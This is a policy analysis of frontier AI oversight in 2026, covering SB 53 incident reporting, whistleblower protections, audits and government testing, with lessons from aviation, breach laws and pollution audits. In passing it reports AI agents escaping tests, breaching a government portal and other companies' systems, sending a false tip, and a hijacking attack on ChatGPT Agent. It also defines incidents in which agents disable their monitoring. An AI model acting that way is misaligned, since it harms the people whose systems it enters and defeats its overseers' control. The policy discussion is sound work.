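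SB 53 would not have required a report on either case, since neither came close to injury or catastrophe. The false tip probably also fell outside the law because it came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California encourages developers to report incidents with models below that threshold but does not require it.

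A shorter deadline would have done little about the false tip, because reporting deadlines usually start at discovery and most of the delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened. The company would have needed better monitoring to catch the tip sooner. But a 72-hour rule could have removed nearly all of OpenAI's delay in Australia. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a government portal for Medicare statistics, it waited a month before telling the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

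A voluntary system also lets companies choose what to disclose, and outside pressure seems to influence that choice. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not show that their models had had none. Meta and Google later disclosed failures too.

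Disclosing an incident can also hurt a company. California sued OpenAI over an incident that the company had disclosed itself, and the EU is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Arnold and Llerena warn that a voluntary system exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones. A mandatory rule reduces this disadvantage because companies can no longer legally avoid scrutiny by staying silent.

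### Proposed changes and the discretion they add

The Reason Foundation defends SB 53's narrow approach because it lets legislators build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. But legislators can do this only if they learn about those risks, and most of the 2026 incidents did not have to be reported, so even people who want few AI rules have a reason to support broader reporting. The main proposals differ in how much discretion they would give officials.

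**Near misses.** GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending mandatory reporting to events that nearly became incidents. In October, federal agencies included a possible definition in voluntary guidance on training and testing AI agents. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and compromises its operator's limits, even if no outsider is affected. A near miss is an event that creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. OpenAI's May escapes would probably count as full control incidents under these definitions.

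The weak point is the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", because almost any earlier oddity can look like a warning after a disaster. An attorney general could then cite a missing report to demand a company's internal records. Legislators could reduce this discretion by listing specific events that developers must report, such as a model accessing a network it was not supposed to reach, using a password nobody gave it, or disabling the software that monitors it.

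GovAI, Arnold and Llerena, and OpenAI want reporting to cover models before release. SB 53 does not entirely exclude these models, since reports must state whether an incident involved internal use. Its requirement that an incident involve harm or deception is a larger obstacle to reporting. An explicit rule for training, testing and internal use would remove much of the doubt about what must be reported, without letting officials approve or block anything. But it would also give them more commercially valuable information, so leaks would do more damage.

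**Periodic reports.** Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers report most incidents on a regular schedule and reserve urgent notices for the worst. In an emergency, a company could send a brief notice first and explain the details after containing the problem. A fixed schedule gives officials almost no discretion, but it can delay reports. With quarterly reports, the state might not learn of an escape in late May until July.

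**Limited rulemaking power.** Arnold and Llerena also want an agency to be able to revise what developers report, because an event that surprises experts this year may be routine next year. This would give officials more discretion than the other changes. An official could define incidents so that the rules mostly affect one disliked company, or demand so much detail that reporting becomes a burden. California's legislators refused to let the attorney general redefine a large developer for similar reasons. They could let an agency change only the list of reportable events and the contents of a report, apply every change to all covered developers, and have each change expire after two years unless the legislature adopts it.

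GovAI would go further and require independent investigations of serious incidents, followed by checks that developers have fixed the problems. Investigators have limited power if they can only establish facts, but if they also decide whether a fix is adequate, they are setting a safety standard. They can also effectively delay a model if the developer may not resume work until they are satisfied.

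None of these changes would cover everyone who runs a dangerous model. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting by outsiders, since many people now run AI agents built on open models. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. If someone released a worm like this, the model's developer might not know. California's portal already accepts reports from the public, but its definition of an incident would exclude most such cases until they caused serious harm. Incidents involving open models below the compute threshold would not count even then.

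### Evidence from aviation

American aviation has a separate system for collecting reports of close calls. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountain ridge while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

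The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA had aviation expertise but no power to punish pilots. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and is still in use.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they consider unsafe. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes call the person for details, and then remove the names. They warn the FAA or the industry about urgent hazards and add some reports to a public database. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no other violation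 in the previous five years. The FAA can still record a violation it learns about from another source.

The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. People will evidently report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient and gain something from reporting. The number of crashes the system has prevented cannot be determined from these figures. Flying became much safer after 1976, but better aircraft, training and navigation all contributed. Because reporting is voluntary, the database also cannot be used to measure how common a problem is. An increase in reports may reflect more danger or only more willingness to report.

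AI laws have no equivalent of NASA's role in aviation reporting. California's reports go to an emergency agency that does not prosecute anyone but can pass them to officials who might. The federal government's plans are further from the aviation model. In October, the White House's AI task force put Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. Michael wrote the memo that the Pentagon used to justify designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic would have good reason to worry about how he might use a candid account of its failures.

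Aviation's immunity for people who report would be harder to copy. A pilot who files a report protects the licence they need to work, but waiving SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would hardly matter to a company with billions in revenue. The company has more to fear from a lawsuit that uses its own report as evidence. GovAI proposes trials of "safe harbor" arrangements that protect companies when they report early and candidly. A limited version could bar the state from using the report itself to seek penalties, but let it prove the same facts with other evidence. Complete immunity would be a mistake, because a company could escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it.

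Anonymity is also less useful to a handful of large companies than to hundreds of thousands of pilots. Readers would have recognized OpenAI in an account of the Hugging Face break-in even if its name had been removed. Anonymity would work better for individual employees, or for minor failures that several developers have in common.

### Evidence from data-breach laws

Since July 2003, California's data-breach law has instead required organisations to notify residents when an unauthorised person acquires certain kinds of their personal data. Every other state eventually passed a similar law. People who receive a notice can change a password or freeze their credit file before a thief uses the data. A company that wants to avoid sending notices also has a reason to improve its security.

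States adopted these laws in different years, so researchers could compare states with and without them. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) used consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. If breaches caused 30% of all identity theft, for example, this would lower the total by only about 1.8%.

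The estimate is uncertain because many victims never complain to the commission, and victims often do not know how a thief got their data. Notices may also have made people more likely to complain, which would hide some of the benefit. An earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. The evidence therefore supports a small benefit, but the laws studied have a much lower reporting threshold than SB 53.

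| | Aviation reporting system | Data-breach laws | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Individual aviation workers | The organisation responsible for the data | The developer; the public may also report |
| What triggers a report? | Anything the person considers unsafe | Unauthorised access to personal data | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe |
| Who receives it? | NASA, which cannot punish the person | The people affected, and often a state official | A state emergency office |
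| What protects the reporter? | Limited immunity and removal of names | Usually nothing | Confidentiality, but no immunity |
| Who else can learn from it? | Anyone, through a public database | Anyone, if the notice becomes public | The legislature and governor, through a yearly anonymous summary, and any agency to which the state forwards the report |

SB 53 also does not require a developer to tell the victim. Hugging Face had to discover the attack for itself, and the Australian government and the Philadelphia police depended on companies that chose when to contact them. A legislature could require a developer that learns its model has entered or deceived an organisation to notify that organisation within 72 hours. This would need no new agency and would give officials almost no discretion. The victim could also start repairing the damage while the developer was still investigating.

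## Protecting employees who report dangers

Incident reporting relies on a company to notice a problem and admit it. Employees can also warn of dangers, which they often see before anyone outside the company does. For example, when models escaped from an OpenAI test in May 2026, an employee who knew could have told the attorney general, but might have lost their job for it.

Insiders can also help after an investigation has begun. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, an employee who knew which records existed could have told the state what to ask for.

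### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. This works for fraud, but it is generally legal to train a model that could help someone design a virus, or to decide that a worrying test result does not justify a delay. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that a federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Most protections for private-sector workers cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing.

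Contracts can also keep employees quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared did not yet involve breaking any law.

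Some insiders resign and speak out. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that in September 2026, people involved in Senate negotiations told Semafor that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated a bipartisan AI safety bill. Resigning can draw attention to a danger, but the person who resigns loses access to any later evidence about it.

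### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 added a section to California's Labor Code (reproduced on FindLaw) that bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, and from making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. The protection has several limits.

Under SB 53, only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. This means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds this definition unclear. The definition might cover everyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can cause a critical safety incident, or only a few members of the safety team. The law generally doesn't cover contractors, even though developers often hire them to test models.

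California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports an illegal act, including a violation of SB 53. A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own safety framework, so the framework's wording affects what employees can safely report. For example, if the developer has promised not to resume a test after an escape until the security team approves, any employee can safely tell the state that a manager broke that promise. Employees have much less to report if the developer has promised only "appropriate" precautions.

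A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, but does not have to be right. However, SB 53 sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk, and nobody can reliably estimate how many deaths or how much damage a new kind of model might cause. In May, an OpenAI employee could have argued that models able to escape a test might eventually attack a power grid, and a company lawyer could have replied that nothing the models had done came close to that.

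The law protects employees who report dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. LawAI notes that the law does not define "federal authority" and that the term may not include members of Congress. The law does not explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press, even in an emergency.

Large frontier developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share reports and its responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but must meet the higher standard of "reasonable cause" to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore follow the rules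 and still have no claim under this section of the law if a manager guesses who wrote the report and retaliates. The law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the author.

An employee who is punished for reporting a danger can sue, and only has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from reporting dangers. The winner can recover legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, so a large company has much more to fear from the lawsuit.

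All of this applies only to frontier developers. In January 2026, LawAI counted two companies publicly known to have passed the compute threshold, OpenAI and xAI. An engineer at a company that keeps its training compute secret may not find out whether the law protects her until she is in court.

### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected contractors, board members and every employee. Legislators narrowed the protection in the first week of September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press reported that December. An analysis for the California Assembly also lists the removal of contractors among the bill's changes. The expert panel behind "trust but verify" had recommended covering contractors and third parties. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said that employees would now have no way to predict whether a danger would cause enough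 damage for them to qualify for protection.

Senator Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late changes. He defended the result as a bold step because it covers unsafe practices that may not violate any law. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, explained that AI companies had warned that some people would use the protection unfairly if too many qualified, and that Encode wanted to protect the public without exposing trade secrets.

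The critics are right that few people qualify, but those who do can report a danger before anyone gets hurt. The critics are therefore less convincing when they claim that, apart from predictions of a rogue-AI catastrophe, employees can report only harm that has already happened. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve death or injury, determines who is a covered employee, not what that employee may report. Federal laws for aviation, cars and railways have for years protected reports of safety hazards, including reports by contractors, so Wiener's claim to have broken new ground is also too strong.

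### Protection elsewhere

New York relies on its general whistleblower law, which uses the "substantial and specific danger" standard and sets no minimum number of deaths. Illinois added similar wording to its own general law in January 2025. Both laws can protect an employee who reports a danger that threatens only a few people, which SB 53's section on catastrophic risk would not cover in California.

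The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a much wider group, including contractors, volunteers and relatives who might face retaliation. It covers only breaches of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger could be a breach. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The AI Office has opened a channel for reports. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use it if they cannot find expert officials at home. But an employee in San Francisco might struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

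US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, now also covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would protect reports of dangers to national security, public health or public safety, and would stop companies from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration.

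| Law or bill | Who can report a danger | What counts | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees with safety responsibilities | Danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, responsible colleagues |
| New York, general law | Employees and contractors | Substantial and specific danger to the public | Managers and public bodies |
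| Illinois, general law | Employees | Substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Managers and government agencies |
| EU directive | Almost anyone with a working relationship | Breach of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, authorities and sometimes the public |
| Proposed federal law | Employees; contractors in the defence-bill version | Substantial and specific danger to the public or national security | The company and the government |

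### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what they had done. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

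The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He was the company's technical contact for that investigation, so he considered talking to METR his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

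Legal protection here depends most on who received the information. METR is a private nonprofit, so it is not on SB 53's list of recipients, and the laws of New York and Illinois do not clearly include it either. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. Courts can read such lists strictly. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that one federal whistleblower law protected only people who went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so a fired executive who had reported his suspicions only to his managers could not use it.

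The researchers would have a stronger case if they had also raised their concerns with a manager or the attorney general before OpenAI dismissed them. They would then need to show that those reports described a violation or a catastrophic danger and contributed to the dismissal. A diagram of OpenAI's servers would not be enough by itself. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it had dismissed other people for similar breaches that involved no safety concern. SB 53 applies only to employment governed by California law, so the terms of each contract matter.

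Even if OpenAI was right, the case shows that a company can invite an evaluator to investigate and then punish an employee for telling the evaluator too much. Evaluators have no protection either, because legislators removed them from SB 53 at the last minute, as Ganz and Koch point out. A confidentiality agreement can stop them from warning a regulator. Legislators could protect employees who honestly answer questions from an evaluator the company has appointed, as long as the answers fall within the agreed scope of the investigation. Companies could still punish unauthorised disclosures to anyone else.

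### Evidence from financial whistleblowing

The employee protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 looks strong on paper but has helped few people. Congress passed the act after accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron. It protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud, and it uses the same burden of proof as SB 53. An employee must first complain to the Department of Labor.

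Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Only 3.6% of employees won at the initial investigation, and 6.5% of those who appealed won at a hearing. In 2008, the *Wall Street Journal* counted 17 rulings for employees among 1,273 complaints, or 1.3%. These figures make the law look somewhat worse than it was, because they do not count settlements as wins and some complaints were probably weak. But Moberly found that officials read the law's limits very strictly and sometimes misapplied them.

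Congress and the courts later widened the protection. In 2010, Congress doubled the filing deadline to 180 days and made clear that the law covered many subsidiaries. The Supreme Court extended the protection to some contractors' employees in 2014, and ruled in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that an employee does not have to prove the employer meant to retaliate. SB 53 lets employees go directly to court, which may spare them some of these problems. But a judge could still use SB 53's definitions of "covered employee" and "catastrophic risk" to dismiss a claim before considering why the company fired someone.

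Under a programme Congress created in 2010, the SEC pays people whose tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, and can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. By September 2024, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. According to the SEC, tips had contributed by September 2022 to cases that produced over $6.3 billion in penalties and repayments. Investigators might have discovered some of these frauds anyway, so the totals do not show how much the programme added.

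There is better evidence that rewards matter. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where people who reveal fraud against the government can often earn rewards under another federal law, but only 14% in other industries. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies whose staff first became eligible for rewards through the SEC's programme with companies whose staff could already earn them under state law. They estimated that the programme reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%.

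Sarbanes-Oxley compensates an employee only after retaliation, and only if the employee wins the case. The SEC pays for useful information whether or not anyone retaliates, which makes reporting attractive to people who expect to lose their careers. But this would be hard to copy for catastrophic AI risk, because the SEC bases its awards on the penalties it collects. Under SB 53's $1 million cap, a 30% award for one violation would be at most $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. A danger that broke no law would bring no penalty and so no award. Legislators could instead pay fixed sums from public funds, but an official would have to decide which warnings deserved a reward, often before anyone knew whether they were right.

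Rewards also attract useless reports. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. A small state office could not handle that volume. Every AI insider surveyed by Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative already had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. A description of how a laboratory isolates its models could help a thief steal them, and a detailed account of a biological test could help an attacker. An employee might also use a safety complaint as cover for passing secrets to a competitor.

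SB 53 limits these dangers by protecting only reports made to officials or people inside the company, and it exempts employees' reports from public records requests. It does not protect employees who steal for other purposes. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The prosecutors did not need an AI law to bring the charge, and a whistleblower law would not excuse such conduct unless it protected secret recording.

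The state's handling of reports is a weaker point. LawAI found no requirement that the attorney general keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, and even an unsigned report can reveal its author if, for example, only four people attended the meeting it describes. Since 2016, federal trade-secret law has given immunity to people who confidentially tell an official about a suspected violation of law, but it does not obviously cover reports of a danger that is legal.

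A legislature could extend that immunity to confidential reports of serious dangers and split the process into two stages. An employee would first describe the danger and identify the relevant records, without including model weights, passwords or instructions for a weapon. Officials with suitable security could then demand the records from the company. This would reduce the harm from a leak, but it would work only if the officials had the legal power to obtain the records and enough expertise to understand them.

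## Independent audits and government testing

Most of the public's information about a frontier model comes from the company that built it. Incident reports and whistleblowers add some, but someone with enough skill and access still has to check whether the company's account is right. Illinois has given part of this work to private auditors, and the American and British governments have their own testing teams.

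### Compliance, capability and acceptable risk

People use the word "audit" for three jobs that need different evidence and carry different dangers.

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. If the framework promises that the security team will approve every test of a hacking agent, the auditor needs the unredacted framework, the approval records and interviews with the staff who ran the tests. The auditor does not need to know how dangerous the model is. The developer has the most to gain from misusing the result, because a developer that made only weak promises and kept them can advertise a clean report as proof of safety.

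A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network. The tester needs the model, enough computing power to run it many times and preferably a version without safeguards, since a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of one. The results could help criminals by showing which attacks worked. An intelligence agency could use early access for its own hacking, or delay a release by testing slowly, as Leicht fears.

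Judging whether a model's risk is acceptable requires all of this evidence, as well as estimates of who will use the model, how well the safeguards will hold and what society would lose by waiting. Honest experts can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. An official who makes this judgement and can act on it has most of the power of a licensing agency, and could declare a model's risk unacceptable because they dislike the company that made it.

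In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a compliance auditor could have checked whether OpenAI read its framework the same way before and after testing the model. A capability tester could have measured how long the model worked on its own, but neither the auditor nor the tester could have settled whether OpenAI should have released it.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require an annual compliance audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

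The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. It also requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier safety. No agency licenses auditors or approves a developer's choice.

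The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's rules on frameworks, model reports and related disclosures. The report must describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also explain the auditor's methods, name everyone who took part and disclose their conflicts of interest. The auditor does not have to judge how good the framework is.

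Developers must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. They may require the auditor to read the documents on company premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor who could not keep copies will find it harder to defend a critical finding that the company later disputes.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy it has redacted, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The senate's text does not entitle the attorney general to the unredacted report, though a lawsuit might force the developer to produce it.

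A bad report does not block a company's releases. However, the attorney general can use it as a reason to sue, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### Verification organisations in the federal draft

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would give auditors a much larger role. Large frontier developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization" within a year of enactment and repeat the process every six months. The director of CAISI would license and oversee these organisations.

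Auditors under the draft Great American AI Act would check compliance, as in Illinois, but would also assess whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of mitigation of catastrophic risks", as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Private firms would judge what level of risk is acceptable, but the government would decide which firms could make that judgement.

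The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes several ways the director could learn more than Illinois will. The director could order an extra audit after a critical safety incident or a substantial change to a model. If a model later showed unexpected abilities, the verifier might have to revise an earlier favourable finding. Verifiers could also refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and would have to if a catastrophe seemed imminent.

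Developers that broke these rules would face fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million. The audit provisions would expire after three years.

### Government testing in the United States and Britain

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. It cannot demand access to a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

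Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in May 2026. The agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The institute also depends on developers' consent and has no power to block a release.

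In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought their other defences made the flaws useless, but CAISI then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A criminal could have used it to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

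This is good evidence that outside testers find things a capable developer misses. But the company chose to cooperate and publish the results, so it is weak evidence of how a reluctant developer would behave.

### The June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second route for government testing on June 2, 2026. It directs officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models", which prompted Leicht's worries about the agency. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners.

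The order calls the arrangement voluntary and states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model.

An earlier version had allowed 90 days. The White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for it in May, then cancelled after a campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to endanger the country's lead over China. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, but the withdrawn draft, like the signed order, was voluntary and ruled out licensing. The draft was more ambitious mainly because it gave the government three times as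 long. Some people in the industry had wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The bar on licensing is weaker than it sounds. It covers only one section of the order, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue on the grounds that an official had turned the voluntary review into a licence. Like Leicht, a legal analysis on Mondaq warns that taking part in the review may be close to mandatory in practice.

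Critics disagree about whether the order does too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects such open-ended orders to give officials new ways to control AI, perhaps including what models output.

Secrecy has made the order harder to judge. The administration finished the details of the tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. According to *A secret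 AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large developers had read it, but open-source developers had largely been left out.

If the test questions were public, developers could train their models to pass and criminals could learn from them, so there is good reason to keep them secret. But the government could publish the deadlines, the procedure for objecting and the criteria for choosing trusted partners without revealing the questions.

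The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes an independent assessment by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

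### Evidence from pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to organise audits comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports and could audit the same plant for only three years in a row.

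A plant could pay an auditor about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time), even though taking the measurements properly cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were apparently making up at least some of the numbers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010, and randomly chose about half for a reform with four parts:

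- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, accurate auditors earned more.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

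score = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

The standard deviation measures how much the readings vary between plants. If an auditor reported 100 units, the college found 160 and the standard deviation was 60, the score was −1, meaning the auditor had reported far too little pollution. The researchers averaged these scores across pollutants. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

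Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for soot and other particles in the air, but repeat readings found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, but only 19% were in that range when the readings were repeated. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system. Incentives therefore explain the improvement better than auditor quality does.

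Six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, because plants changed their behaviour when an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

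The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers limit the influence of extreme readings. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and the colleges to start colluding.

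### Evidence from financial audits after Enron

When Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning about $52 million a year from the company, more than half of it for services other than the audit. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted such services and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit body that registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine them. American companies still hire and pay their own auditors, though a committee of independent directors must now choose them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined.

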